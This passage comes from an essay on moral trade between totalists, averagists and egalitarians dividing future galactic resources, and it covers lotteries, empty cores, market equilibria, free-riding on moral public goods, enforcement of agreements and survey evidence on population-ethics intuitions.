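| The averagist uses both shares | 1,800 | 90 |
| A fair coin toss decides who uses both | 1,900 (expected) | 50 (expected) |
| A lottery gives the totalist a 60% chance of both | 1,920 (expected) | 42 (expected) |

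The totalist is indifferent between one share for certain and an even chance of two. The averagist much prefers an even chance of no people at 10 to a certainty of half as many as the totalist would create by winning, because the first such people lower the average most. Devoting a tenth of all the resources to them lowers it from 90 to 48, and devoting the rest lowers it by only another 38. Both parties prefer the lottery to the division whenever the totalist's chance of winning is between 50% and about 91%.

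Ord describes a similar solution for two people who plan to spend a Sunday afternoon on separate moral projects. They could achieve much more together, but each thinks that joining the other's project would be slightly worse than working alone on their own project. They can flip a coin and both work on the winner's project. Ord adds that a side payment is usually better than a gamble. For instance, the person whose project they choose could redirect some of their charitable donations to the other's favourite cause. A totalist and an averagist who each care about a single number have no such side payment to offer, but parties with more varied interests might.

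The toss gives both parties a reason to abolish the division. But it also leaves the loser with nothing, the opposite of what made a stratified utopia attractive, and it appeals only to parties willing to gamble with the whole future. The calculation assumes that both maximise expected value. Suppose they are instead as cautious as the person in Buchak's example of the risky start-up, who gives a probability p of doing better a weight of only p². The totalist then needs a chance of winning just over 70%, but the averagist will accept the lottery only if that chance is just under 70% or lower, so no odds satisfy them both.

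The averagist also has less reason to gamble if many people live elsewhere. If 10,000 people live at welfare level 10 beyond the reach of either party, the division raises the overall average by 0.0791 and the fair toss raises it by 0.0798 in expectation. This is because a large background population makes the averagist value lives almost additively, as a totalist does.

The loser would also have to honour the result. A losing averagist could raise the average from 10 to 17.3 by taking back a share, and a losing totalist could raise the total from 1,800 to 1,900. Ord points out that most forms of consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results, imply that one should break a deal if nobody can enforce it and breaking it would not harm one's reputation. Two consequentialists who understood this would toss the coin only if they had a contract that the loser could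 not escape.

### Groups that would do better by leaving

With three or more parties, a bargain between two of them can make someone else worse off. If an averagist pays B's owners to leave their territory empty, a totalist in a third share will regret the loss of 99 billion lives and may offer B's owners more to create them. The averagist could then outbid the totalist, or try to ally with the totalist against B. In some situations, this bargaining has no natural end.

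Shapley and Shubik (1969) illustrated the problem in *On the Core of an Economic System with Externalities* with what economists call the garbage game. Suppose three neighbours each have a bag of garbage that they must dump in somebody's yard. Each bag does one unit of harm to whoever receives it, and the neighbours can compensate one another with money. The total harm is three units, so however the neighbours divide it, some pair bears at least two. That pair could do better by dumping both of its bags on the third neighbour, who can dump only one bag in return. But the third neighbour now bears two units, and can win over one member of the pair by offering a better deal.

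In game theory, the core is the set of outcomes that no group of players could improve on by acting alone. In the garbage game, the core is empty whenever there are three or more players, because all but one of them can always dump their bags on the one left out. With two players the core isn't empty, because a player who acts alone still gets the other's bag and so can't do better than an outcome in which each bears one unit.

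A settlement would resemble this game if each of three parties had an extra galaxy that it could use in two ways, each objectionable to a different neighbour. Any two parties could then agree to use their galaxies in the ways the third objects to. Three averagists could not make such a deal, because a low average is equally bad for all of them. The danger is greater when the parties object to different things, such as large populations, inequality and the loss of wilderness.

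The game also depends on who has which rights. If nobody may dump garbage in a yard without its owner's consent, each neighbour can keep their own bag, and no group can do better by leaving. A share-based settlement gives its parties something closer to the opposite right, since each may use its own territory however it likes, even if its neighbours object to the results.

In other cases, the outcome depends on how outsiders respond when a group leaves. One plausible assumption is, roughly, that cooperation breaks down and each outsider then looks after its own interests. In *The core of an economy with multilateral environmental externalities*, the economists Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens show that, on this assumption, countries that pollute one another can make an agreement that no group of them would gain by leaving. The agreement coordinates cuts in pollution and includes payments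 between countries.

An agreement to limit populations could work in the same way. Suppose there are a hundred shares like the two in the coin-toss example. Each party wants as much total welfare as possible in its own share, but also values each unit of the overall average as much as 5 units of that total. If all the parties agree to create 10 people at 90, each values the result at 900 + 5 × 90, or 1,350. Now suppose one party leaves the agreement and creates 100 people at 10. If the others continue as before, the average falls only to 82.7, and the party that left values the result at 1,000 + 5 × 82.7, or about 1,413. If all the others respond by doing the same, the average falls to 10, and each party values the result at 1,050.

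Leaving is therefore attractive only if the others keep their populations small. They might warn that they won't, but this would be hard to believe, because once somebody has left, the remaining 99 parties have a collective interest in keeping the agreement among themselves. Each then gets 1,313, which is slightly worse than before but much better than 1,050.

### Markets among people who care about others

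The parties might prefer to trade resources in a market without negotiating over each other's plans. *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium* (Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues, 2011) examines competitive markets in which people care about what others have as well as about their own consumption. It proves that a person's purchases don't depend on other people's consumption and opportunities exactly when that person's preferences are separable, meaning that the person ranks bundles of goods for themselves in the same way whatever everyone else has. If everyone has separable preferences and always wants more for themselves, the market reaches the same equilibria as it would if everyone were selfish.

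A totalist can therefore buy and sell resources for share A without knowing what share B contains, but an averagist can't while the number of people in A is undecided. Egalitarians are a less obvious case. Standard economic models of people who dislike inequality satisfy the separability condition, because each person in these models compares a single number for their own welfare with the numbers for others. But a share contains many people, and an egalitarian's ranking of ways to distribute welfare among them can change with the population of B. These models therefore don't show that an egalitarian who controls a whole share would behave as a selfish person does.

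Even when the theorem applies, the market can produce a result that everyone would like to change. In a variation on an example from the 2009 version of the same paper, two people have one unit of a good each, and a third person has none. Each of the two values a unit for the third person at two thirds of a unit for themselves. Neither gives anything away, because they would lose 1 and gain only 2/3. But if both gave their unit to the third person, each would get 4/3 instead of 1, and the third person would also be better off.

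Dufwenberg and colleagues also show, more encouragingly, that a market can reach any efficient outcome after the right transfers of wealth if people's preferences are separable and extra resources can always be distributed in a way that benefits everyone. The second condition rules out people so hostile to each other that wasting everything would be efficient. A totalist and an averagist satisfy it, because extra resources could improve the lives of people who already exist, which raises both the total and the average. But the theorem doesn't apply to them because the averagist's preferences aren't separable.

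Separability doesn't prevent groups from leaving, either. In another example from the 2009 version, three people with separable preferences have one unit of a good each. The first cares twice as much about the second's consumption as about their own, the second cares in the same way about the third, and the third about the first. Anyone who holds some of the good would rather give it to the person they favour, so the core is empty if outsiders don't respond. But if the third person might react by destroying what they have, the second won't join the first in an agreement that leaves the third out, and there are stable outcomes again. Totalists and others with additive values who care about different things might therefore also fail to find a lasting agreement.

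Heidhues and Riedel (2007), in *Do social preferences matter in competitive markets?*, found two further limits to the comparison with selfish people. People who care about others typically stop behaving as if they were selfish when they face uncertainty, and their concern for others affects the market when there are public goods, which benefit people whether or not they pay. Uncertainty and public goods are both likely in a divided future, because nobody will know exactly what distant galaxies contain, and a high average or a small gap between shares is a public good for everyone who cares about it.

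### Leaving the cost to others

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) examines goods that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. In its example, a million people each own a galaxy, which they can use either to run simulations of themselves or to create something they all value, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy devoted to the shared good, and doesn't value anyone else's simulations. If they act separately, they all choose simulations. If they all switch to the shared good, each gets a million times as much of something worth a thousandth as much to them, and is a thousand times better off. But each person would do even better if everyone else switched and they didn't.

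The hundred parties who care about the overall average are in the same position. Whatever the others do, each gains by creating 100 people at 10 in its own share, but all lose if they all do so. Caring about equality can create the same problem. Suppose a hundred rich parties each value a unit of aid to a poor share at a twentieth of a unit for themselves. None will send aid alone. If each sends one unit, each gives up one unit but values the hundred units of aid as much as five units for itself.

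The temptation to free-ride exists only for parties that also have other aims. If everyone cared only about the overall average, they would all rank outcomes the same way and have no reason to leave the work to others. Free-riding is a problem for people who sincerely care about the average or about equality, but care more about their own community. Such people are probably more common than pure averagists.

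Forethought doubts that the problem can be solved by a contract under which each party contributes only if enough others do. If the contract requires everyone to sign, a single refusal defeats it, even one made by mistake. If it requires only 90% to sign, each party may hope that enough others will sign without it. In Forethought's models, such contracts usually fail with thousands or millions of people unless the gains are enormous. A settlement among a dozen large parties would be much easier to arrange, since each could see that its refusal would matter.

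Parties might also change their own values to avoid paying. Someone who expects such an offer could arrange to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody would include them. The others would then pay for something this person had originally wanted too. If everybody changed their values in this way, nobody would pay. Forethought considers offering the contract to everyone who has ever cared about the good, but doubts that this would fully solve the problem, because parties would then race to commit themselves before the contract's designers did.

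Forethought therefore currently favours a government that can tax everyone to pay for shared goods. Such a government fits awkwardly with a division into shares, whose point is to let each party run its own territory. It would also give the shares a common authority, which Nagel thinks is the source of duties of equality between people. And it might pursue goals that some taxpayers dislike. Forethought gives the example of people coordinating to leave vast regions of space as nature reserves, which it regards as having no value but which an averagist would welcome.

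Parties who see their own choices as evidence about what similar parties will do might need less enforcement. Such a party can't expect to save its own money while the others pay, because its refusal suggests that they will refuse too. Forethought thinks this reasoning could be a strong motive for supporting shared goods. But it would work only for those who accept the underlying theory of rational choice and think the others reason much as they do.

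Dependence between shares also gives rivals leverage, because they may be able to make a party's share less valuable without touching it. Moorhouse and MacAskill, writing for Forethought, warn that threats could undo much of the benefit of trade, even if parties carry out only a few of them. The loss would be especially large on views that give more weight to bad things than to good ones. Totalists would be vulnerable too, since they care about what happens elsewhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is worth trying hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires considerable sacrifices, but they aren't sure that all parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them, or that such a system would last.

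### Promises and minimum standards

Averagists and egalitarians might keep their agreements because they think it wrong to break them, even when a breach would lead to a better outcome. Ord notes that a strict rule against lying and promise-breaking can make someone a more attractive partner in moral trade, because others know they will do what they agreed to. Such a party could even accept the coin toss and honour a loss. But its successors would have to feel bound by the same promise, perhaps for millions of years.

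For people who don't fully trust each other, Ord suggests regular checks, or a deposit that either party would forfeit by breaking the deal. Regular checks work well for commitments such as Paul's vegetarian diet, because Victoria can stop donating if he goes back to eating meat. They are less useful if B's owners have secretly created 99 billion people. Those lives will always count in the average, so the averagist could punish the breach but not undo it. A large deposit would be better because it would discourage the breach.

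It is also uncertain how many people would want to make such deals. For *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, Pelc surveyed about 4,300 people in the United States before the 2024 presidential election. In one of the deals, a Democrat and a Republican both redirect their political donations to a neutral cause. Large majorities were open to moral trade, even on reproductive rights. But people with stronger views were less willing, and the most common practical worry was that the other side would not keep its word. The parties to a settlement might well have unusually strong views, though they would also have much more to gain than these respondents did.

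A better-written agreement could remove much of the conflict before anyone has to rely on trust. In the coin-toss example, each share could support only two kinds of life. Suppose each could also support 24 people at 40. If both parties chose this option, total welfare would be 1,920 and the average would be 40, compared with 1,900 and 17.3 under the original division. Both parties would gain without having to gamble. The next table shows the value of the two arrangements under several views, using α = 0.4 for the egalitarian and β = 0.9 for the rank discounter, as in earlier examples.

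| View | Each party does as it likes | 24 people at 40 in both shares |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | 1,900 | 1,920 |
| Average utilitarianism | 17.3 | 40 |
| Totalist view with an inequality penalty | 1,318 | 1,920 |
| Rank discounting | 90 | 358 |

A minimum welfare level of 40 would not be enough to bring this about, because the averagist could still create 10 people at 90. Total welfare would then be 1,860, which is worse for the totalist than having no agreement. The agreement would also have to require at least 24 people in each share. Even then, both parties would be tempted to cheat. The totalist could raise the total to 1,960 by creating 100 people at 10, and the averagist could raise the average to 54.7 by creating 10 at 90.

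Whether the totalist and the averagist can reach a deal depends on how much welfare a share's resources can produce. If a share could support only 20 people at a welfare level of 40, two such shares would produce 1,600 units of welfare, and the totalist would refuse. But it seems likely that an intermediate plan would usually be available, and the averagist gains so much from removing the least happy lives that the two should often be able to agree.

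Different clauses would help with different views. If the agreement fixed the number of people in each share, averagists' preferences would become separable, and they could take part in markets as totalists would. Egalitarians' and rank-weighters' plans could still depend on what B contained, and a rank discounter would also want a high minimum standard of living.

All such clauses require the parties to agree on how to measure welfare, which could be difficult. In the same Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect rival ideals of a good life to grow further apart as technology improves. A life that maximises pleasure might become an unvarying state of bliss with hardly any meaningful desires, which people who value satisfying desires might consider a poor life. These two groups would interpret a clause requiring everyone to live at 40 or above differently. A limit on numbers is easier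 to check, though even that requires agreement about who counts as a person.

### How many people think this way

If few people care about averages or equality across distant shares, a settlement could make special arrangements for them with little loss to others. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) provide some evidence in *Population ethical intuitions*. In online experiments in the United States, they found that most people care about both total and average welfare, and that the balance depends on the case.

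In one experiment, 789 participants compared civilisations that differed only in size. A strict averagist would be indifferent, but participants generally preferred more happy people to fewer, and fewer unhappy people to more. The preference for more happy people weakened as the numbers grew and reversed in the largest comparison, where participants slightly preferred one billion happy people to ten billion. The median participant put the ideal size of a happy civilisation at 1.5 million people. The instructions ruled out overcrowding and resource shortages, but some participants worried about crowding anyway.

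Another experiment kept total welfare the same and varied the average. Participants strongly preferred 4,000 people at 60 to 6,000 people at 40. Many didn't notice that the totals were equal, but those who calculated them correctly had the same preference.

When the two aims conflicted, participants didn't always favor the same one. They tended to prefer 100,000 people at 90 to 1,000 people at 100, as totalists would. They were roughly indifferent when the larger population was at 70. When it was at 50, they preferred the 1,000 people at 100, even if the larger population contained a billion people. Many seemed to want a fairly high standard of living before giving much weight to population size.

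In the experiment closest to a divided future, participants considered a world of 1,000 people at welfare level 100 and judged whether adding another 1,000 people at a lower but still positive level would make it better. They were told that the two groups lived so far apart that they "will never meet". Participants still tended to think the outcome worse if the additional people were at 10. When the original 1,000 people were at −100, participants tended to prefer adding 1,000 more at −90, which raises the average by creating more people who suffer terribly. These answers suggest that distance alone does not stop people from comparing populations.

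But few participants were consistent averagists. Depending on the case, between 17% and 40% gave the most strongly averagist answer, and between 7% and 16% gave the most strongly totalist one. Asked a more general question, participants on the whole said it is good to create happy people even if they are less happy than average, and bad to create unhappy people even if they are less unhappy than average. More than a quarter gave a totalist answer to the general question and averagist answers to the specific ones. In two experiments, Caviola and colleagues asked some participants to follow their first reaction and others to think carefully. Those who thought carefully gave more weight to total welfare.

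Asking these questions slightly differently could produce different answers. Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, considers the statistical analysis valid but warns that framing effects are hard to avoid in surveys of this kind and that some of the results seem contradictory. The participants also chose between imaginary civilisations at no cost to themselves. Someone who prefers a world without an additional 1,000 people at 10 might still give up nothing to prevent their existence, and so would be unlikely to disrupt a settlement in which others create them.
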